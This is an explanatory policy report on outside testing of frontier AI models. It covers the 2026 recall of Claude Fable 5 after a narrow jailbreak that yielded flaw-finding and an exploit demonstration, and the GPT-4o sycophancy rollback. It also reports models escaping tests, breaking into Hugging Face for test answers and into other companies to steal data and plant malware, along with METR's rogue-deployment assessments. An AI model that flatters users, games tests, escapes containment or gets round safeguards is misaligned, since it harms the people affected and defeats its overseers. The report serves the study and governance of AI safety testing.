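Most jailbreaks would not matter under SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Franco's misinformation jailbreaks of Fable 5 would not qualify. A biology jailbreak might, unless the model only repeated information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. To be useful as evidence, a test would therefore need to show both that the model answered and what its answer added to the information already available.

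SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. These are mainly cases of actual harm, stolen model parameters or loss of control over a model, so a jailbreak during a test would not normally count.

A convincing test could show that a developer's claim was wrong, but that would prove only part of a case about a false statement, because the developer could reply that it had believed the claim and had good reason to. An earlier private report could weaken that defence. Suppose a tester tells a developer on 1 March that a universal jailbreak for biological weapons works on its model, and on 1 April the developer announces that nobody has found one. The report would make it hard to argue that the announcement was an honest mistake. The Attorney General could demand a copy even if a bounty agreement stopped the tester from publishing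 it, but would first need some reason to suspect that it existed.

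## The recall of Claude Fable 5 after an outside finding

An outsider who finds a weakness in a public model usually can't make the developer do anything about it. But in June 2026, a finding by researchers at Amazon led the US government to force Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

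| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells officials about the finding |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
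| 1 July | Fable 5 goes back on general sale |

### How the finding reached the government

In testing that Anthropic arranged before the launch, its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but some testers found narrower ones. SC Media reported that the public bug bounty produced two, each for a specific task. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. It was therefore not very surprising that a new narrow jailbreak was found soon after launch.

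According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon first told Anthropic about its finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reported instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), but public accounts describe only Amazon's finding in detail.

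An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

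US rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the order meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

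### What the two sides disagreed about

Amazon's researchers found that when they reworded a request Fable 5 had refused, it identified several security flaws in software. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, gave the administration's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's full hacking abilities, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

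Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company also disputed the alleged refusal. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's first position was to do nothing because the issue was not real, while a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Nobody has published a record of the calls, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

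Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls, read the unpublished paper at Anthropic's request. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Turning Fable 5's answers into scripts for testing the repairs took several manual steps. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new flaws in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

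Moussouris concluded that Amazon hadn't bypassed a guardrail, because people who defend software need a model to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. But Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use its repairs to locate the flaw.

Moussouris's reading is the best public evidence of what the paper contained, although Anthropic chose her to review it. An official's description of her as a "radical Democrat" is irrelevant to whether she read it correctly. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The letter is weaker evidence about the finding, since Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the paper. They could, however, speak from experience about what other models already do.

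Much of the dispute arose because Anthropic and the administration judged the finding by different standards. Anthropic looked at what Fable 5 had produced, while the administration was more worried about the capabilities its safeguards restricted. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, because someone who gets past its safeguards still has a model less capable than Mythos.

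### The test on weaker models

Anthropic tried to settle the question by giving the tasks in Amazon's report to less capable models. It reported on 30 June that many of these models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

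If the result is right, these particular answers would have given an attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere. In that case, recalling Fable 5 also could not have kept the demonstrated ability from foreign attackers, who could use Kimi K2.7 instead.

But Anthropic ran the test itself while it was trying to get its product back on sale. It did not publish the code, the models' answers or the number of attempts. The open letter from the security experts provides some independent support, since it made a similar claim about GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and other Claude models, but the experts did not repeat Anthropic's test.

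The tasks were also too easy to show how much the technique could unlock. Fable 5's underlying model is much better at hacking than Haiku 4.5, but both models could do these tasks, so the results don't show what would happen on tasks that only the stronger model can do.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi thinks there was no jailbreak but gives a good version of the opposing argument, which is that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the worrying part is that it got out. thezvi also proposes an experiment that could answer this argument. Testers would take real, unrepaired software with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit it using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the person using Fable 5 did no better,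 the technique would probably not be giving attackers Mythos's special abilities.

Ordinary customers can no longer run this experiment on the version Amazon tested, because Anthropic changed the safeguards before putting Fable 5 back on sale. Anthropic could still do so if it has kept the old classifiers.

The government may also have had evidence beyond Amazon's paper. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, and a White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". If the government's tests got more dangerous help from Fable 5 than Amazon's did, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would not address those results. Without published results, this is only a possibility.

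### How severe the finding was

The scores below rate the finding on the draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the recall. They are estimates based on the public evidence.

| Criterion | Evidence about Amazon's technique | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Eight weaker models reproduced the exploit demonstration | Zero for the outputs in the report, unknown for harder targets |
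| Breadth | It revealed several flaws but produced one exploit demonstration | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponization | The request was simple, but the test scripts took several manual steps | Low to medium |
| Discoverability | Few people knew the technique at first, but Anthropic and the press soon described it | Low at first, then the maximum |

A capability gain of zero ends the scoring, so the finding would rate CJS-0, the lowest level, which Anthropic's own scale calls informational. The order would then have taken the model away from what Anthropic says were hundreds of millions of people because of a finding at that level.

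That rating depends almost entirely on Anthropic's test of weaker models. If the technique also worked on flaws that only Mythos could find, the capability gain would be well above zero and the other three scores would count too. Moussouris argued against the recall by claiming that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, but under the draft the lack of a quick fix could count towards a higher rating.

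The exploit demonstration is harder to dismiss than the rest of the finding. In the post that introduced the scale, Anthropic listed fixing simple or already known flaws as harmless work that its classifiers are not meant to block, and developing exploits as high-risk work that they are. Anthropic called everything the technique had unlocked "routine defensive cybersecurity work", which seems fair for the repairs. Defenders also write exploit demonstrations to check that a flaw is real, but Anthropic had decided to block exploit writing in Fable 5 anyway.

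None of this contradicts Anthropic's claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak, because Amazon's technique was a narrow one.

### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic worked with the government on a new safety classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9%. The difference matters when people can retry. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 69 tries at a 99% block rate, and after about 693 at 99.9%.

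Anthropic did not say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording. A classifier trained to recognise one technique may be much worse at stopping a new version of it, so the figure doesn't show that Fable 5 became 99% safer against hacking in general.

The fix caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the problem would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but the fall in Fable 5's debugging score in Mercor's July retest suggests she was largely right that the model would become less useful. Anthropic reduced the interruptions in later versions, so at least part of this loss was temporary.

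Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But according to a US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that its first changes were not good enough and it had to make more. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap that the government wants closed.

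The public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5 only through Anthropic and an unnamed official. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations shortly before the recall. CAISI did publish assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. A similar report on Fable 5 would have shown readers what CAISI tested and how much the new classifier helped.

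### What Anthropic agreed to

The recall also changed how the government would test future models. Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier and wider access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The partners would work alongside Anthropic's technical staff and could attack both the model and its safeguards before release. The company also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it built in response, so that officials could test them. It said it would set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

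Anthropic presented these promises as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation and linked them to its work on the executive order of June 2026. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls made the arrangement sound less voluntary. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported three conditions: Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

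The settlement gave independent testers less than it gave the government. Anthropic opened its HackerOne programme for hacking jailbreaks, but gave the early access to the government. Neither side promised to publish the results of future tests.

### Why this finding led to a recall

Amazon's researchers reported a problem within two days of the launch, and the model was offline by the end of the next day. An ordinary tester who found the same technique would have been very unlikely to get this response. Amazon is a large government supplier, and its chief executive could speak directly to the Treasury Secretary. Franco's study later confirmed hundreds of harmful answers from Fable 5 but led to no known recall.

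Amazon had access to Mythos as one of Anthropic's selected partners, while most outsiders could test only Fable 5 and Opus. Moussouris says Amazon's researchers put the same requests to all three models.

Amazon had conflicting interests. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so a recall would cost it money. But it also develops models that compete with Claude and has reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. Guessing at its motives therefore doesn't help much in judging the finding. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government. After the redeployment, *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a statement from its cloud business, said it was important to appropriately address problems found after release.

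If Amazon had published the paper with any dangerous details removed, other researchers could have checked Anthropic's main argument within hours by giving the same requests to GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Keeping the paper private protected little once Anthropic and Moussouris had publicly described the technique. It also left readers dependent on descriptions from people with something at stake. For example, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws in its 12 June statement, then added in its 30 June post that Fable 5 had produced an exploit demonstration.

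The finding was probably not the only reason for the recall. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

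These other motives could help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, even though the safeguards Amazon had found a way around were on Fable 5. Mythos 5 already ran with fewer safeguards, so fixing those on Fable 5 would not have made Mythos 5 safer. The order took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to find and repair flaws.

Neither Anthropic nor the government had set a threshold in advance for when a jailbreak should lead to a recall. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, since every leading model has them. That is a strong objection to a general rule, but not to a stricter standard for models with unusually dangerous abilities. The administration seems to have had something like this in mind, but had not stated it beforehand.

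CNAS proposed a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and then choose a response that matched the risk. The agencies could ask for a fix, limit access to users with verified identities or, in the worst cases, take the model offline. This process would have produced an independent version of Anthropic's weaker-model test before anyone decided on a recall, and officials could still have acted within days. Senator Mark Warner similarly called for Congress to set clear rules for testing and approving models, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

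The government's power to do this again is also uncertain. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules do not normally cover software that people use remotely. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Another developer might challenge a similar order in court, which could delay the response to a tester's finding for a long time.

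### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o just as quickly in 2025, without a government order. The update, released in ChatGPT on 25 April, flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. People posted examples online, including replies that praised plainly bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

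OpenAI later explained why its own checks had failed. The update had done well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the good results. The problem became obvious within a weekend, once millions of people were using the model for ordinary conversations.

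The evidence of ChatGPT's flattery was much easier to check than Amazon's. Anyone with access could ask a similar question and see whether the answer was absurdly flattering, so nobody had to rely on an unpublished paper. OpenAI also agreed that the behaviour was a fault, and it had an earlier version ready to restore. Anthropic, by contrast, thought its model was doing mostly harmless work, and a fix required training a new classifier that would also get in the way of paying customers.

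Users couldn't have forced OpenAI to act if it had disagreed, but they could complain or switch to another product, which gives a developer a good reason to fix a fault that annoys its customers. That pressure is much weaker for a jailbreak, because most customers never notice it and the people who use it don't want it fixed.

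## Whether testing after release can replace access before it

Fable 5 was offline three days after its launch, and OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o just as quickly. If outsiders can expose a fault that fast, a developer might reasonably ask why it should let anyone test a model before release. Early access can delay a launch and requires sharing an unreleased model with people who might leak it.

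The argument for relying on post-release testing alone has five premises:

1. Serious harm begins only when the public gets the model.
2. Outsiders find serious flaws before attackers use them.
3. Developers can correct a flaw once someone finds it.
4. The public version is enough to test the safety claim.
5. A finding leads to a correction.

The argument that testing after release can replace access before it is strongest for the safeguards of a model that runs on the developer's own servers, and weakest for an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities.

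### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, describes three ways an unreleased model can hurt the public. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue a goal nobody intended while it works inside the company, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR thinks powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen, which a laboratory has to keep secure long before it has a product to sell, than like a car. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because a car mainly endangers the people who use it.

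This was mostly a forecast when METR wrote it, but in July 2026 the public learned that models had done real damage during tests. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. One of the models was already public and another was still in testing. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing at the time. The models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another.

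These break-ins were far less serious than the disasters METR had in mind. But they happened during the developers' own tests, so no customer with an API account could have discovered or prevented them.

Serious harm can therefore begin before release. But giving outsiders access shortly before launch may come too late to prevent it, because a company's staff may have been using the model for months by then. According to the Future of Life Institute, the outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI had deployed it broadly inside the company, while xAI said that those of Grok 4 finished before broad internal deployment. More early access could also add to the danger, because every extra organisation that handles an unreleased model could make a mistake like the one in Anthropic's cases, where a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet.

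METR recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely, along with better security and monitoring. It still thought testing before release was probably necessary, because it can prevent harms such as criminals using a public API for hacking.

A year later, METR tried out a check on internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' full reasoning, and see non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

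According to Wiblin in *Landmark new METR report*, a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic as part of the same effort, playing an evil Claude and looking for ways to get away with such a deployment. Testing public products could not have answered METR's question, which was about models the public didn't have and monitoring the public couldn't see.

### How long a flaw stays dangerous

A simple estimate shows why the ability to correct a flaw matters so much:

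harm = misuse per day × (days to find the flaw + days to fix it)

Suppose attackers exploit a flaw ten times a day, outsiders take three days to find it, and the developer takes one more day to fix it. That makes 40 cases of misuse before the fix. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't fix their copies, and misuse continues at 3,650 cases a year.

If early testers had an even chance of getting the flaw fixed before release, they would prevent, on average, 20 cases for the hosted model and more than 1,800 in the first year alone for the downloaded one. With these invented numbers, early access is about 90 times as valuable for open weights.

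The estimate treats all misuse as equally bad, but for some dangers a single case would be a disaster. If a flaw led to a disaster once every 1,000 days on average, the chance of at least one would be about 0.4% over four days and 31% over a year.

The real gap between hosted and downloaded models is probably smaller than this. Attackers will abandon an old model once they can download a better one, so misuse falls over time even though the flaw remains. Hosted models also often stay vulnerable for much longer than a day. A published jailbreak for DeepSeek V3.2 still worked on V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API, and adaptive attacks worked more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. The quick responses to Fable 5 and GPT-4o are close to the best case, and in both cases the developer stopped the harm by withdrawing the product or the update.

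### The race between testers and attackers

Public testers are fast because there are so many of them, but attackers can start searching on the same day. If testers find a flaw at a rate of *a* per day, attackers find it at a rate of *b*, and the fix takes *t* days, the chance that the developer fixes it before any attacker finds it is:

*a* / (*a* + *b*) × e^(−*bt*)

Suppose testers would take two days on average to find a flaw and attackers would take ten. Testers find it first about 83% of the time, but attackers keep looking while the developer works on the fix. The chance of fixing the flaw before attackers find it is about 75% if the fix takes one day and about 10% if it takes three weeks. For downloaded weights, the chance is practically zero. Publishing the details of an attack before the fix is ready helps attackers find the flaw much sooner, so testers have a good reason to wait.

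Outsiders are best at finding flaws that are common and easy to recognise, like GPT-4o's flattery. They are likely to be slower to find rare behaviour, or problems in answers that only a biologist can judge. Even Anthropic, with full records of its own tests, took months to notice that its models had broken into other companies' systems. Nobody knows how often attackers find a flaw before outsiders do, because a successful attacker has little reason to tell anyone.

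### What public access leaves out

Public access is a fair way to test claims about safeguards, but not claims about the underlying model or about versions the public never gets. Testing those claims requires deeper access, which need not come before release. A developer could give testers a version without safeguards after launch, as companies that signed the EU's code have promised to do for some evaluators. Early access can also be shallow, as Artificial Analysis found with Fable 5.

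### Whether anyone acts on a finding

The recall of Fable 5 was an exception, because most testers can't get a government to act on what they find. Acting on a finding is also harder for a developer after launch, when customers already depend on the product. When SecureBio found before release that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help people evade DNA screening, OpenAI could correct the model without removing anything customers were already using.

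But a developer can ignore a private warning without the public knowing, which is harder with a published one. Early testing also delays a launch only if the developer agrees to wait, which Anthropic did not do for AISI with Fable 5.

### How much time and freedom early testers get

Early access has often been too short for thorough testing. The table shows some of the access periods that miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

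| Model | Released | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
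| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

An AI model did most of the research for this list, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list covers only tests whose length someone disclosed, so these tests may not be typical. xAI, for instance, told the Future of Life Institute that one of its outside testers had more than five weeks, but it did not name any of the testers.

The EU's code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk. None of the tests in the table lasted that long, although METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. Three business days is barely enough even for light automated tests, which the AI Security Institute expected to take one or two weeks, including checking and reporting the results.

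Apollo Research got its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second version two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment, because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Readers of the system card could at least see that Apollo had reached no conclusion. If Anthropic had written only that Apollo had tested the model, readers might have assumed that the model had passed.

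The limits on what early testers can publish may also still apply after launch. OpenAI treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including those of early versions and snapshots. A problem found in a snapshot that is never released can therefore stay confidential even after the finished model is public. OpenAI also has the final say on which of the testers' findings appear in its system cards. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their own methods, but the company's experts rated how harmful the model's answers were and wrote the reports.

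METR got better terms for its 2026 assessment, because the four companies had no right to approve the public report. But any of them could have quietly dropped out before agreeing to disclose anything, and they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot to its conclusions. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor particularly relevant, and said its need for good relations with the companies had affected such decisions. Few evaluators are this open about their compromises, but others that depend on companies' invitations probably make similar ones.

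Testing before release also doesn't catch everything, as the first-day jailbreaks of GPT-5 suggest. However, a developer may already know about a flaw when it releases a model, as Anthropic did with some narrow jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5.

### The US government's pre-release review

The American government has tried to make early access more regular without requiring it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

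The order rules out any licence requirement. It sets no minimum period of access, so a developer could offer a single day. Its tests measure hacking ability, and it provides no comparable process for biological weapons or misaligned behaviour.

An earlier draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some people in the industry wanted to cut this to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump postponed signing that draft on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he did so after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders.

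The government was already testing models before release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in late June the White House was pressing Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models for review. According to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the government also worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to a hacking-focused version of Gemini.

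Officials showed the review framework to large technology companies on 4 August, but only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The review would exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This is reasonable if those models are too weak to be dangerous, but if some are capable enough to be dangerous, the exemption covers the models for which a check before release matters most.

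The public has also been getting less information from the government's testers. CAISI was told to stop publishing its evaluations, supposedly as a pause while officials put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research. Its officials, who now work under the name CAISSI, had also been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

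A secret review may well make models safer, since officials can privately persuade a developer to fix a problem, but it does much less to help outsiders check safety claims. If a developer announces that the government tested its model, readers can't tell what the testers tried or what they found, so they have to take the announcement on trust too.

### Audits, mandates and public scrutiny

Brundage and colleagues describe public information and products as valuable but insufficient for checking a developer's safety claims, because outsiders can't see whether the developer has softened or withheld bad results. The audits they propose would cover the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses internally.

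They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend it as a baseline for all advanced AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more non-public information and cover more of the company. Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4, which nobody can yet carry out, would rely still less on trust. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

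The paper has several authors from organisations that already assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could gain money and influence if audits became standard, which is a reason to look closely at who would supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate supervisory body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Freedman and Hadfield want to go further and write outside checks into law. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. They point out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly. In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, secureainow also wants Congress to require outside evaluations and cites METR's findings about internal agents. Those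 findings support checking internal models more than they support requiring a test before each launch, since METR deliberately did not tie its assessment to releases.

OpenAI calls outside assessments critical but describes them as an addition to its own tests. The company decides who gets early access and whether to launch. After the recall of Fable 5, Anthropic promised earlier access only to the government.

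Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) that the public should be able to learn from an evaluation whether a developer's claims are sound, and that the government's secret review makes this impossible. Londoño also warns that a voluntary scheme could become as restrictive as a licence, and proposes publishing the definitions and criteria while keeping secret only what would help an attacker.

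Smaller companies have a more practical complaint. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published.

Publishing the criteria would let outsiders judge whether the tests were sensible, but they couldn't repeat a test on a version they can't use. Someone with access would still have to run it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) offers one way to do this while keeping the tests classified. Under the order, the NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have cleared staff and secure facilities.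 They take no money from AI developers but depend on government funding, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the White House.

Another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would set up a separate body to fund and accredit evaluators. Its premise is that safety claims rest entirely on tests by developers or by assessors they choose. This is an exaggeration, since Anthropic did not choose Franco, but it is much closer to the truth for tests of models without their safeguards.

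### Combining early access with public tests

Most of these proposals would add to public testing without replacing it, and several arrangements already combine the two.

Staged release gives outsiders time to test a model before the developer has released everything. Nobody had agreed on a test result that would stop the release of Kimi K3's weights, but a developer could announce in advance that it will not publish a model's weights if, for example, the model scores above a set threshold on a hacking test.

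**Continued access** lets the same testers keep working after launch, which matters because they often test an early version, as METR did with GPT-4.5, and the developer may change the model before releasing it. Suppose a model answers 3 of a tester's 300 harmful requests before release and 15 of the same 300 after launch. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the tester could ask the developer what had changed. Repeating the test takes little extra work because the testers already have the questions and know how to grade the answers.

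The AI Security Institute also suggested retesting when a developer adds a tool such as web search or lets customers train the model further. It suggested the same when outsiders find a new way to get past safeguards or build better agent software, because either can make a model more dangerous even though the developer has changed nothing. CAISI's agreements with developers already provide for assessments before and after release.

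**Public retests** let people who never had early access check the results of pre-release tests. For example, a developer could give its outside testers 600 requests before launch and publish half of them with the scores. Anyone could rerun the published half on release day, while the testers kept the rest secret in case the developer trained the model on the published ones. This would not work for requests that are too dangerous to publish, or for tests of the model without its safeguards.

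Early testers can do some of this themselves, because they don't need OpenAI's approval to publish independent tests of the released model. If OpenAI blocked a report on an early version, the testers could look for the same problem in the released model and publish what they found. But they wouldn't be allowed to reveal what they had seen earlier, and the public safeguards might hide the problem.

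For open-weight models, developers can simulate what attackers will do after release. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to train the model to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking, to see whether an attacker could push it past the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. Outside experts reviewed the methods and results over several weeks. In response, OpenAI changed its training process and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

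The experts did not repeat the experiment, because OpenAI thought few organisations outside the large AI companies could. But once the weights were public, anyone with the equipment and skills could try to make gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI had. If they succeeded, it would be too late to withdraw the model, but OpenAI would know to test the next one harder.

None of this covers models that stay inside the company. For those, METR proposes assessments at regular intervals, whether or not the developer is about to release anything. It planned to repeat its own exercise in late 2026, and now lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted such assessments. The companies give METR free use of their models for its research, so it has to stay on good terms with the developers it assesses.
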